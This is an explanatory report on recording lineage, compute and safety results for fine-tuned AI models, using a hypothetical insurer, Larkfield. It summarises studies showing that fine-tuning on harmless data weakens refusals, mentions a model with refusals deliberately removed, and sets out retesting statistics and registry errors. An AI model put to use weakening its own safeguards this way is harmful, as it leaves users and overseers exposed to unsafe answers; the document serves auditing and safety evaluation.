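Casper and colleagues would count all the compute a developer uses on a project, including compute for teacher models, discarded versions and recomputation. They would exempt work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, so that the rules don't discourage it. They would also exclude the compute used to train open models that the developer obtained for free, partly because the records for such models are often inconsistent. Regulators could still count any model the same developer released recently, for example in the previous six months, to stop developers from releasing half-finished models in order to exclude their compute.

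This exclusion can greatly reduce the total for a derived model. Larkfield's total would be 4.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, because both Alder-8B and Alder-8B-Med are open, compared with 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> under the Commission's cumulative rule. Both figures are correct, though they differ by a factor of 150,000. Thomson's declaration uses the Commission's formula but leaves out the open base, which makes it closer to Casper and colleagues' approach. A compute entry is therefore ambiguous unless it names the counting rule and lists the base model separately from later training.

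Casper and colleagues recommend an itemised report with the calculation, estimates and exemptions for each activity. For Larkfield, this could be a table with one row for each of the three training runs, showing who supplied the compute figure and how they arrived at it.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone can count the parameters of an open model, but its weight files do not record how many tokens it was trained on. The files are the same size after one trillion tokens as after 15 trillion, and the weight comparisons that help establish parentage don't give a token count either. Outsiders therefore depend on the developer for D in the 6PD formula, and for chip-hours and utilisation in the hardware formula.

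By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified at least 201 models that it estimated used 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and another 126 that possibly did, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. For more than a third of these candidates, there was too little public information to determine whether they had reached that threshold.

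Outsiders can check whether a detailed declaration is internally consistent. Thomson-1.0-Large took 87,842 chip-hours, and Chen and colleagues put the cost of the final run at under $450,000, or about $5 per chip-hour. The two figures are consistent if that was roughly the rental price. Readers still could not detect a run that the developer left out of both figures.

Stan's (2026) *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers since 2 August 2026. The Commission can also demand information, which is more useful for checking compute declarations because testing a model's behaviour doesn't reveal how many operations went into training it. Training logs and cloud bills would be much better evidence. Providers submit their notifications through a confidential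 system, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, so customers and researchers cannot use those filings to check a public model card.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model. It must consider whether people other than the developer could verify that a model is covered. Under the current definition, they usually can't unless the developer publishes its token counts or chip-hours.

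## Safety records after fine-tuning

Larkfield can correct its compute entry by adding up training runs, but it can't calculate a new refusal rate from the old one, because a safety result describes how one set of weights answered certain prompts under certain settings. Experiments since 2023 have shown that fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can make a model answer requests that its parent refused.

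### How harmless data weakens refusals

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests in the last stages of training. A later fine-tune on claims letters contains no harmful requests, so the training doesn't correct the model if it starts to refuse them less often.

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions and answers. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that both models then gave more harmful answers on average than the original models.

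In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in newer models. They built SafeTune, a library of tools for measuring and restoring lost refusals, and trained LoRA adapters for four models on up to five kinds of harmless data, with one pass through the data per run. The table shows the average refusal rate on seven sets of harmful prompts.

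| Model | Before | After mathematics | After code | After Dolly | After medicine | After law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | 77.5% | 51.1% | 40.4% | 56.5% | 51.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | 72.5% | 13.6% | 33.9% | 62.4% | 42.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 47.2% | 43.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | 60.9% | 65.2% | 34.4% | Not tested | Not tested |

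The rate fell in 15 of 16 cases, and in eleven of those it fell by more than 15 points. Seth and colleagues ran each case only once, so the smallest changes, of less than six points, could be noise.

The subject of the training data is a poor predictor of how much fine-tuning weakens a model's safety. Training on code cut Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate from 78.1% to 13.6% but barely changed Qwen3-4B's. Larkfield therefore can't rely on a result from a company that fine-tuned a different model on similar letters.

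A model's measured safety also depends on the test used. After medical training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench, another common set of harmful requests. A model card that gave only one of these figures would be accurate but misleading.

A model's safety behaviour can change after fine-tuning even when its performance on its main task stays stable. In a separate case study, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. The model's score on medical exam questions hardly moved, from 52.5% to 50.6%, while its refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 87.0% to 57.5%.

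General safety tests can also miss harms specific to a product. After the researchers fine-tuned a credit-risk model on 1,035 loan decisions, its refusal rate on general harmful prompts fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on prompts designed to elicit unfair lending decisions, the share of answers that used attributes such as sex or religion as a justification rose from 66.7% to 95.8%.

The paper also reports that refusals on the lending prompts collapsed, but the original model refused only 8.3% of them. All the lending percentages are multiples of 1/24, so the test may have used just 24 prompts. If so, refusals fell from two to none. The result is a good reason for an insurer to write its own tests, but it is too small to show how much fine-tuning changes such behaviour.

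### What causes the loss, and attempts to prevent it

Fraser and colleagues tested whether the content of the training data or the process of fine-tuning makes a model less safe. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on the usual questions but replaced the human-written answers with the model's own. The model became only slightly more likely to fulfil harmful requests, so the content or format of the human-written answers seems to cause most of the loss of safety.

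Researchers disagree about how fine-tuning weakens a model's safety behavior. Some locate refusals in a small part of the weights that ordinary training overwrites. Others have found that safety and ability can't be cleanly separated, which would make it harder to preserve safety while changing what the model can do.

*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training method that restricts changes to both the weights and the signals that pass between layers. The paper reports that the method reduced harmful answers more than other defences across four models. But Seth and colleagues found that several published defences did barely better than ordinary fine-tuning when they tried them on other model families. A note on a model card that the developer used a defence therefore can't replace a test result.

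Developers can also try to repair a model afterwards. One method raised the medical model's HarmBench refusal rate from 57.5% to 72.0% in under five seconds. Another method, applied at full strength in a separate run, lowered the rate to 13.5%. A repair changes the weights again, so the repaired model needs its own hash and test results.

### Why one retest can mislead

Fraser and colleagues measured how much a safety score depends on details that most developers would consider unimportant. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on Dolly and on a sample of Alpaca. The versions of the datasets they used each had 14,624 question-answer pairs and no safety questions.

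Each run made five passes through the data, and the researchers saved the model after every pass. They repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that controls chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. Including the runs on the model's own answers, this produced 150 models.

Every model received the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, ten in each of 44 categories. Another language model judged whether each answer helped with the request, and the harmfulness score is the share of answers that did. Training on Dolly or Alpaca always raised the score, but by different amounts. After four passes through Dolly with identical data and settings, one copy of Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.73 and another scored 0.82, a difference of about 40 requests.

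Answers also vary between tests of a single model, because language models usually choose each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the model always picks the most likely token. At a temperature of 0.7, five tests of an unchanged model gave different scores, and the fine-tuned models generally varied more than the originals. In one example, a model rebuked a user for a racist request on one attempt and wrote racist remarks on another.

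If Larkfield has already chosen the file it will serve, the seed no longer matters, and it can reduce the remaining uncertainty by testing that file several times. But if it retrains every month, each run produces a new model, and last month's score could be several points off for the new model even when the recipe is the same.

The paper describes both starting models as instruction-tuned, but it links to the versions without instruction tuning. If the researchers used those versions, the differences between seeds would remain, but part of the rise may come from the models learning to follow requests of any kind rather than from a loss of safety training.

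GPT-4o-mini was an exception. It became less likely to fulfil harmful requests after Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service. According to OpenAI's log, the company had checked the new model against its usage policies before making it available. The researchers suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards during or after fine-tuning, so this result is weak evidence about models that developers fine-tune on their own computers.

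### How to test whether an old result still holds

Larkfield's registry contains a refusal rate that Alder-8B's developer measured. If Larkfield tests its 4-bit file and compares the two rates, it can't separate the effect of its changes from differences between the tests. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that scores from nominally identical evaluations can differ by as much as 20 percentage points.

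A better method is to test both models again, side by side:

1. Choose prompts that nobody used to train either model or to choose between versions.
2. Decide how large a change would make the old result unusable.
3. Give both models the same prompts with the same system prompt and temperature.
4. Use the same grader for both sets of answers, and don't reveal which model wrote which.
5. Calculate the difference between the two rates and a 95% interval around it.

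Using one grader removes errors that affect both models equally, but not errors caused by a change in style, so a person should read some of the answers, especially where the two models' grades differ. Larkfield should also include harmless requests that sound alarming, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones.

*Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) applies this paired design to simulated classifiers. The results show why an auditor should choose the interval formula and the acceptable change in advance. In 2,000 simulated audits of whether updates had changed the gap in error rates between two groups, switching from one standard interval formula to another increased correct verdicts from 78 to 376 and wrong verdicts from 3 to 43. The remaining audits were inconclusive.

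Both formulas used the same data and produced intervals of the same width. Part of the problem is that Ceross and Zhu compare the absolute sizes of gaps, which random variation tends to inflate. A simple difference between two refusal rates doesn't have this bias, but an auditor who chose the formula after seeing the data could still influence the verdict.

### How many prompts a retest needs

Suppose Larkfield wants to detect a rise in unsafe answers from 2% to 5%. It accepts a 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none, and it wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size, known as 80% power. If the samples for the two models are independent, the number of prompts for each is

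n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 − 0.02)² ≈ 585.

The value 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. A slightly more exact formula gives 588, so Larkfield needs roughly 590 prompts per model. Detecting smaller changes takes many more prompts.

| Rise in unsafe answers | Prompts per model |
|---|---|
| 2% to 10% | About 140 |
| 2% to 5% | About 590 |
| 2% to 4% | About 1,140 |
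| 2% to 3% | About 3,830 |

With the 440 prompts in SORRY-Bench, Larkfield would detect a rise from 2% to 5% about 68% of the time. Detecting the largest losses takes far fewer prompts. On HarmBench, the share of requests that the medical model failed to refuse rose from 13.0% to 42.5%, and about 35 prompts per model would usually be enough to detect a change of that size.

Running 118 prompts five times each provides different evidence from running 590 distinct prompts once each. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that repeating a prompt measures how much a model's answers to one request vary but doesn't test the model on new requests. Rewording the same request has a similar limitation.

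Results for individual categories are much less certain. If a model refuses all ten SORRY-Bench prompts in a category, its true rate of unsafe answers there could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

### Example – Larkfield compares two versions

Larkfield gives the same 600 harmful prompts to Alder-8B and to its 4-bit file. Before starting, it decides to keep the old refusal rate only if the test rules out a rise in unsafe answers of one percentage point or more.

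| | 4-bit file gives a safe answer | 4-bit file gives an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alder-8B gives a safe answer | 566 | 22 |
| Alder-8B gives an unsafe answer | 4 | 8 |

Alder-8B gave 12 unsafe answers (2%) and the 4-bit file gave 30 (5%). Only the 26 prompts on which the models differed affect the comparison. The rise is (22 − 4) / 600, or 3 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(26/600 − 0.03²) / √600 ≈ 0.0084.

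The 95% interval is 3.0 ± 1.6 points, or 1.4 to 4.6. The whole interval is above one point, so Larkfield has to replace the old rate. If it had used a different set of 600 prompts for each model and found the same rates, the interval would have been wider, from 0.9 to 5.1 points, and the test would have been inconclusive.

Suppose instead that both models had given unsafe answers to 2% of separate sets of 600 prompts. The matching rates would not show that the old result still held, because the interval for the difference would extend about 1.6 points either side of zero. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a one-point rise, Larkfield would need about 3,100 prompts per model, even if fine-tuning had not changed the true rate. Publishing the new result with its interval is usually easier than proving that the old one is still good enough.

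Larkfield should also keep the result for each prompt. If 22 answers had become unsafe and another 22 had become safe, the average would not have changed. Reynolds gives a real example in which adding irrelevant text to benchmark questions typically changed average scores by 0.7 percentage points, but changed scores on individual questions by an average of 6.8 points, up or down.

### Which evidence to keep and which to replace

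Reynolds argues that after an update, a developer needs to recheck only the claims in an evaluation that depend on what changed. The developer can often reuse the task definition, the rules for choosing test cases, the scoring method and evidence about unchanged parts of the system. Claims about the model's outputs need new evidence when the model changes materially.

The amount of retesting should depend on the stakes, how much the developer knows about the change, and how broad a claim it wants to make. If a provider won't say what changed, the customer should not assume the old results still apply and should approve the model for fewer uses.

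For Larkfield, this leads to the following division.

| Evidence | What to do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, grading rules and pass marks | Carry forward | They don't depend on the weights |
| Alder-8B's test results | Carry forward, labelled as the base model's | They are still true of Alder-8B |
| Tests of an input filter on its own | Carry forward if the filter and its settings are unchanged | The filter reads the user's prompt before the model does |
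| Accuracy of the automatic grader | Spot check | The new model may phrase refusals differently |
| Results for a copy in another file format with identical weights | Spot check | Only an error in the conversion should change the answers |
| Refusals of harmful and harmless requests | Redo | Fine-tuning can change both |
| Resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards | Redo | It depends on the weights |
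| Bias in insurance decisions | Redo, or test for the first time | General safety tests may not cover it |
| The model and its filters together | Redo | Different answers may get past the filters |

A spot check can find a broken grader or a failed conversion, but it can't confirm a low rate of unsafe answers. A 50-prompt test would often miss even a rise from 2% to 10%.

The case for full retesting is that to skip any tests, a developer has to predict what an update will affect. The experiments with SafeTune suggest that such predictions are unreliable, since training on harmless code removed most refusals from one model and hardly any from another. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that passing tests of its answers before an update can't guarantee a model's safety afterwards, though the proof doesn't show how often models that pass become unsafe in practice.

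Merging creates a similar difficulty. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that combining adapters may invalidate the assumptions under which somebody tested each one.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends testing an update in the configuration that users will receive, with tests that were not used to select it. Suppose Larkfield trains five versions and keeps the one with the best safety score. Part of that version's advantage is probably luck, so its score would tend to drop on new prompts. The record should contain the score from the new prompts.

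The two positions overlap, because Reynolds also wants new evidence about outputs after a material change. Repeating all the automated tests usually takes little compute. Running 600 prompts through an eight-billion-parameter model takes about 4.8 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP if each prompt and its answer total 500 tokens. That is a thousandth of the compute Larkfield used to fine-tune on claims letters. Grading the answers with a model of the same size would roughly double the compute for testing.

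Larkfield can therefore repeat all its automated safety tests whenever the weights change. Selective retesting makes more sense for expensive work, such as several weeks of testing by outside experts.

### What derived models' cards say about safety

Few developers publish even a short statement about the safety of a derived model. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, started from a January 2026 snapshot of Hugging Face and collected fine-tunes and adapters of four small models. They used a keyword filter to narrow the 2,688 model cards to 1,298, then used a language model to judge whether each of those documented safety-related intentions or measures.

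| Base model | Derived models | Cards that document safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,253 | 60 | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 562 | 41 | 7.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 324 | 36 | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 549 | 10 | 1.8% |
| **Total** | **2,688** | **147** | **5.5%** |

Many more cards described the training method (1,060) or named the dataset (362). Cards for larger models documented safety slightly more often. Of 3,353 models derived from Llama-3.1-8B, 324 (9.7%) had cards that did so.

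The share of cards with actual safety test results is probably lower than 5.5%, because the question about safety was broad. If a card says that the developer removed the model's refusals, Han and Takahashi count that as a safety note in their table of the models they later tested. Such a statement is a useful warning, but it doesn't show that anyone tested the model.

By comparison, Chae and colleagues found safety-specific fields for 75.2% of the 500 most-downloaded models, though the two studies used different methods, so the comparison is only rough. They found that popular models' cards, too, frequently rely on general safety statements, such as that a model may produce harmful content, without describing the tests or the failures they found. They propose a separate safety card that would name the models that influenced a new one, explain where its safety training came from, and report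 tests under realistic attacks.

Han and Takahashi also tested some of the derived models. The table compares seven models in the Llama-3.2-1B family with Meta's instruction-tuned version on five sets of harmful prompts.

| Derived model | Safety note on its card | Difference in safety score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Trained for content safety | −14.2 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | None | −5.7 |
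| code-instruct | None | −3.1 |
| CyberXP_Agent | Recommends human oversight | −2.0 |
| Abliterated | Refusals removed | −1.9 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | Safety documented | −1.1 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | None | +6.2 |

The model whose developer trained it on a content-safety dataset scored lowest, and a model without a safety note scored highest. Han and Takahashi call safety notes "a poor prior" for deciding which models need attention. Seven models are too few to establish a general pattern, but the results show that a reader can't treat a safety note as a test result.

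The paper's average fall of 4.9 points includes Meta's original Llama-3.2-1B, which never had the instruction tuning. The seven derived models alone fell by an average of 3.1 points.

Aegis-SFT-DPO may also have started from a different model than the comparison implies. In the layer the researchers measured, its weights differed from those of the instruction-tuned model by 18.3%, as did those of the original Llama-3.2-1B. This suggests that its developer started with the original and added some safety training. If so, the model didn't lose 14 points through fine-tuning. A wrong or vague lineage entry can therefore lead to a wrong explanation of a safety score.

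The researchers gave every model a system prompt with instructions to refuse unsafe requests, which may explain why the model without refusals scored only 1.9 points lower. In a check of repaired models, their three automatic judges all agreed on only about 22% of answers, so small differences in the table may not be real.

### Evaluation cards and shared result records

A safety score is more useful when the record explains how the score was produced. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a common format and public collection for evaluation results, which otherwise appear in incompatible files, papers and blog posts. The EvalEval Coalition, made up of researchers from several institutions, launched the project in February 2026. IBM Research says the collection contains more than 22,000 model results across 2,200 benchmarks, converted from 31 formats.

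*Evaluation cards* present such results to readers. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, combine them with descriptions of the benchmarks and basic facts about the models. Each card indicates four things:

- whether the record includes the settings needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature and prompt template
- how much of the expected documentation is present
- whether the developer or an outsider reported the result, and any known risks of the benchmark
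- whether scores from different sources are comparable.

The cards also identify which part of a benchmark a score refers to. For example, they link a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, to an accuracy result on MATH-500, a smaller version. They could similarly link a safety score to one category of harmful request, so that a developer could repeat the right test on a derived model.

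Reuel and colleagues applied the system to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. When a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the fields for these settings and the developers had filled in none. Some developers may have published the settings outside the collected records.

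Independent confirmation was also rare. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. A registry that copies a single published score should therefore also record its source and settings.

Evaluation cards need accurate model names to work for derived models. The system matches different spellings to one model, such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" in the paper's example. This helps readers find results, but combining a dated snapshot with an undated name could hide a change between versions. If Larkfield submitted its results only under "alder-8b", the system could attach them to the original developer's model. Larkfield should include the hash of the 4-bit file, the prompt version, the grader, the settings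 and the date, so that a customer can repeat the test on the right model.

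## How automated record-keeping introduces errors

Suppose Larkfield retrains its model every month. Each version needs new hashes, lineage, compute figures and test results, and few companies would enter all of these by hand. Software can copy most values from the programs that produced them, which prevents typing mistakes and forgotten updates. But it introduces other errors, and it can repeat the same error in every record it writes.

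### A record's route through a pipeline

MLflow is a widely used open-source registry that stores each model under a name and numbers its versions. A version can have tags (short labels), a free-text description and aliases such as "champion". MLflow also links a version to its run, which is the stored log of the program execution that produced it.

Larkfield's pipeline has four steps:

1. A training job fine-tunes the model and logs its settings to MLflow as a run.
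2. The job registers the new files, and MLflow creates version 5 of "alder-8b".
3. MLflow sends a message to a card generator, which writes the model card.
4. A deployment tool moves the "champion" alias to version 5, and the server loads that version.

Each step relies on what the previous one wrote, and no step compares the finished record with the weights.

### Errors at registration

Some training happens outside the pipeline. An engineer might fine-tune the model on a borrowed computer and bring back only the weights. MLflow's *Model Registry Workflows* shows how to register such a model by loading the saved file, logging it and naming it. The result looks like any other version, but the example logs no training settings, so Larkfield's card generator would find no dataset or token count for it.

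A program can also create a version by supplying the file location and run ID as two separate values. If a script combines this month's files with last month's run ID, and nothing rejects the mismatch, the record for version 5 will list the wrong training data and possibly the wrong parent.

A record can give the wrong parent model even when it identifies the training run correctly. Many Hugging Face models have a configuration file, config.json, with a field that records where the training program loaded the starting model from. Suppose Larkfield's job always loads its starting model from a folder called /models/current. In March the folder contains Alder-8B, and in April it contains the March fine-tune. Both records list the parent as "/models/current", which doesn't identify either model.

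Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, found entries of this kind, such as the temporary folder /tmp/tmp9vq9eg_x. Of the 317,133 language models they studied, 93% had text naming a starting model in either this field or the model card, but the researchers could match fewer than 151,000 parent–child pairs to models in their dataset. They also warn that a developer who copies the configuration file from a sibling model may record the sibling's parent by mistake.

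Restarting a job can create duplicate registry entries. ZenML, which makes a tool for building pipelines, warns that one of the tool's steps registers a model every time the pipeline runs. If Larkfield's pipeline fails after registration and someone restarts it, the registry will contain versions 5 and 6 from what was meant to be one training run. Their weights may differ, because training involves randomness. If the safety results are attached to version 5 and the alias points to version 6, customers will use a version that nobody tested for safety.

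### Lost and repeated messages

MLflow's *Webhooks* describes a still-experimental feature that can send messages from the registry to other programs when somebody creates a version or changes a tag or alias. The list of events does not include editing a version's description or deleting a version, so a card generator that relies on these messages will miss both.

If the receiving program returns a temporary error, MLflow retries up to three times by default, after waits of roughly one, two and four seconds. A card generator that is unavailable for a minute while it restarts will therefore miss the message about version 5. The published card will still describe version 4 until someone compares it with the registry.

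MLflow does not retry after most other errors, including error 400. The example receiver in the documentation returns this error when a message has a timestamp later than the receiver's own clock. If that clock is only two seconds slow, the receiver will reject messages that arrive promptly.

A message can also arrive twice. Suppose a gateway between the two programs times out and returns error 504, although the card generator has already done its work. MLflow retries after a 504, so the generator processes the same event again. If it adds each run's compute to a running total, the claims-letter run will count as 9.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP instead of 4.8 × 10<sup>18</sup>. Larkfield can prevent this by making the generator recalculate the total from a list of distinct runs. MLflow also sends a delivery ID that a receiver could use to recognise repeats, but the example receiver uses it only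 to check the message's signature.

### Copied text and changed meanings

A card generator may copy a statement that is true of a different model. Larkfield's folder still contains the README for Alder-8B, which gives a 2% rate of unsafe answers. The generator copies this figure onto the card for the 4-bit file, whose measured rate is 5%. Cards for derived models are often short and templated, so they may contain little else that would reveal the mistake to a reader.

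A field can also change its meaning while its name stays the same. Larkfield's training job used to log 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> in the field "training_flop", which included the base model's compute. An engineer then changed the job to log only the latest run, 4.8 × 10<sup>18</sup>. The card generator still prints the value under "Total training compute", so the published total falls by a factor of 150,000. A format check would accept either value.

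MLflow has also replaced a field in a way that could cause similar confusion. Users once marked their deployed model version with the stage "Production", but since MLflow 2.9.0 they have been advised to use an alias instead. The migration code in MLflow's documentation adds the alias but does not clear the old stage. If Larkfield later moves the alias from version 4 to version 5, version 4 can still have the label "Production", and a program that reads the old field will report the wrong version.

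### Aliases that move without the record

When someone moves an alias to a new model version, code that loads the model by that alias picks up the new version the next time it runs, without anyone editing the code or registering anything. A card that describes "the champion model" can therefore become wrong as soon as the alias moves. Conversely, a server that loaded version 4 into memory may keep using it for days after the registry lists version 5 as the champion.

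Default aliases can also lead testers to test the wrong version. In Google's registry, the first version of a model automatically gets the alias "default", according to Google Cloud's *How to use model version aliases*. Commands that don't specify a version use the default version. A test script that omits the version number could therefore keep testing version 1 after customers have moved to version 5.

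Version numbers are safer than aliases but apply only within one registered model. When a developer copies a model from a staging area to production, MLflow gives the copy the next number in the production list. Version 5 in staging might become version 2 in production, so a test report should include the hash as well as the number.

### NVIDIA's model card generator

NVIDIA has published test results for software that writes model cards. The user supplies a link to a model's repository or uploads a file. The software divides the documentation, configuration files and code into passages, then searches for those most relevant to each field of the card. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, writes the entries from those passages, and a further step checks the entries. The card has an overview and four sections, which cover bias, explainability, privacy, and safety and security.

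NVIDIA tested it on public repositories for four of its own models and four from other developers. Completion is the share of fields with meaningful content. Accuracy is the share of those filled fields that were correct. These are the company's own figures for the overview part of the card:

| Model | Completion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 8B | 97% | 92% |
| Cosmos Reason 2 | 94% | 82% |
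| Parakeet | 92% | 87% |
| Proteina | 94% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3, Evo2, Gemma and Llama (average) | About 89% | About 80% |

NVIDIA also gives overall figures of 91% completion and 76% accuracy, which are hard to reconcile with the table because no row has an accuracy below about 80%. The overall figures may include the four additional sections. An AI-generated summary at the top of the page attributes the 76% to third-party models, but the article attributes it to the whole test set, so the summary may have attached the number to the wrong models.

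NVIDIA then removed all PDF, Markdown and text files from five repositories and ran the software on the rest, mainly code and configuration files. Completion fell to 61% and accuracy to 28%. The two accuracy figures are not directly comparable because the second covers only "verifiable fields", which NVIDIA does not define.

NVIDIA says the software reports "not found" instead of guessing, but the results support this only in part. At the overall rates, a card with 100 fields would have about 69 correct entries, 22 wrong ones and 9 blanks. Without documentation, it would have 39 blanks and about 44 wrong entries if the 28% accuracy rate covers only filled fields, or about 33 if that rate counts blanks as errors. Either way, the card would have fewer entries and more of them would be wrong, assuming that the verifiable fields are typical of the rest.

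Conditions for many derived models are probably closer to those in the second test than the first, because their repositories contain little documentation. Alder-8B-Med, for example, has a five-line card. In the standard test, NVIDIA scored each field against the source documentation, so the accuracy figure measures faithful copying. If a repository contained the parent's README, an entry copied from it would count as correct.

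### What generated bills of materials contain

An *AI bill of materials* (AIBOM) is a machine-readable list of the models, data and software that went into an AI model. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated an AIBOM for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. They used a free tool from OWASP, a software security organisation. The tool collects information from a model's repository and scores the AIBOM's completeness out of 100.

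The score has five categories. In each one, the tool divides the number of fields present by the number expected and multiplies the result by the category's maximum points. It then reduces the total by a percentage if too many important fields are missing.

| Category | Maximum points | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Required format fields | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata, such as purpose and supplier | 20 | 40% |
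| Basic facts, such as name and licence | 20 | 82% |
| Model card content | 30 | 20% |
| Links to other sources | 10 | 68% |

Erfan and colleagues excluded any file that they could not parse. Among the remaining AIBOMs, the average score was 54.3 and the highest was 68.7. All of them had every required field, but those fields give little information about the models because they contain only the format's name and version, a serial number and the document's version number. They still supply more than a third of the average score.

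The fields that matter most for safety were usually empty. Only 16.7% of the AIBOMs listed technical limitations and 9.8% had a safety-risk assessment. Almost all AIBOMs (99.99%) had a description, but only 211 descriptions (0.22%) contained more than placeholder text.

The tool probably caused some of these gaps. None of the 97,940 AIBOMs had an entry for intended use, ethical considerations or evaluation metrics. Some developers had very likely written about at least one of these, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's limited ability to extract information may have affected the results. An empty field could mean that the developer gave no information or that the tool failed to find it, so the 9.8% is better evidence of what this tool produces than of how many developers assess safety risks.

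### SemFin and predicted values

Other software fills gaps by prediction. Ajibode and colleagues built SemFin, which predicts five facts about a language model: its task, licence, architecture type, software library and reuse method (how someone derived it, such as by fine-tuning or merging). It works as follows:

1. It lists the names of the settings in the model's config.json file, ignoring their values, and adds the tags from the model's Hugging Face page.
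2. It removes very common names and any tag that exactly matches a possible answer.
3. It turns the remaining words into numbers, giving rarer words more weight.
4. A separate classifier for each field chooses the most likely answer. The classifier consists of several hundred small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

The method works because deriving one model from another often leaves traces in these settings. For example, compressing a model to 4 bits usually adds a setting for the number of bits.

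The researchers measured accuracy by cross-validation, training on part of the data and testing on the rest in rotation. They then tested the final classifiers on 16,579 models they had set aside. For comparison, they tried two simpler methods that copy the most common answer among a model's relatives. The last column shows the better of the two, counting only the models for which it gave an answer.

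| Field | SemFin, cross-validation | SemFin, final test | Copying from relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software library | 98.9% | 94.5% | 95.0% |
| Architecture type | 97.8% | 97.7% | 98.2% |
| Task | 93.4% | 91.3% | 82.1% |
| Reuse method | 91.4% | 83.2% | 68.0% |
| Licence | 78.6% | 74.2% | 67.6% |

The highest figure, 98.9%, is for the software library, which is easy to predict because a few libraries account for most models. Another classifier in the same comparison had an overall accuracy of 96.8% on this field, but its accuracy averaged across libraries was only 26.2%, compared with 78.5% for SemFin.

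Even the correct answers for the reuse method are uncertain, because Ajibode and colleagues derived them from keywords and allowed only one method per model. Larkfield's model went through fine-tuning, merging and quantization. If those keywords appear in its tags, the rules label it "merge". If they appear only in its name, the rules use whichever comes last. The researchers say to interpret the accuracy as recovery of declared patterns, which may differ from a model's true history.

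SemFin also never examines the weights. Larkfield's claims-letter model could have the same configuration file and tags as Alder-8B, and SemFin would then make the same predictions for both.

SemFin always gives an answer, while the simpler methods gave none for 7.5% and 16.6% of the models. The paper's largest gain, 31.4 percentage points over the reuse method, counts each missing answer as an error. When the researchers left those models out, the gain fell to 27.2 points. This scoring favours software that always guesses. Guessing may be reasonable for a survey of the whole site, but it is risky for an individual record.

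Licences show why predicted values should stay labelled as predictions. About 188,000 models in the dataset had no stated licence. If SemFin filled them all in at 74.2% accuracy, about 48,000 would be wrong. The true number could be higher, because the test used models with all five fields filled in, and their licences may be easier to predict. A predicted licence also doesn't give anyone permission to use a model. If the developer of Alder-8B-Med never chose a licence, a predicted "Apache 2.0" shows only what developers of similar models tend to choose.

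If a registry stored these predictions as ordinary values, nobody could later separate them from the developers' own statements. The next classifier might also learn from them as if they were correct. Ajibode and colleagues mention a safer use, which is to suggest values while a developer uploads a model. If the developer checks and accepts a suggestion, it becomes the developer's own declaration.

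### How completeness can rise while accuracy falls

A completeness score counts filled fields, and a format check tests whether each value has the right type. Neither tests whether the value describes the model correctly. Suppose Larkfield's record has 20 fields, eight of them blank, and a generator fills in seven of the blanks, three of them correctly. The number of filled fields rises from 12 to 19, but four of the new values are wrong.

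| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Filled fields | 12 | 19 |
| Correct entries | 11 | 14 |
| Wrong entries | 1 | 5 |
| Completeness | 60% | 95% |
| Share of filled fields that are correct | 92% | 74% |

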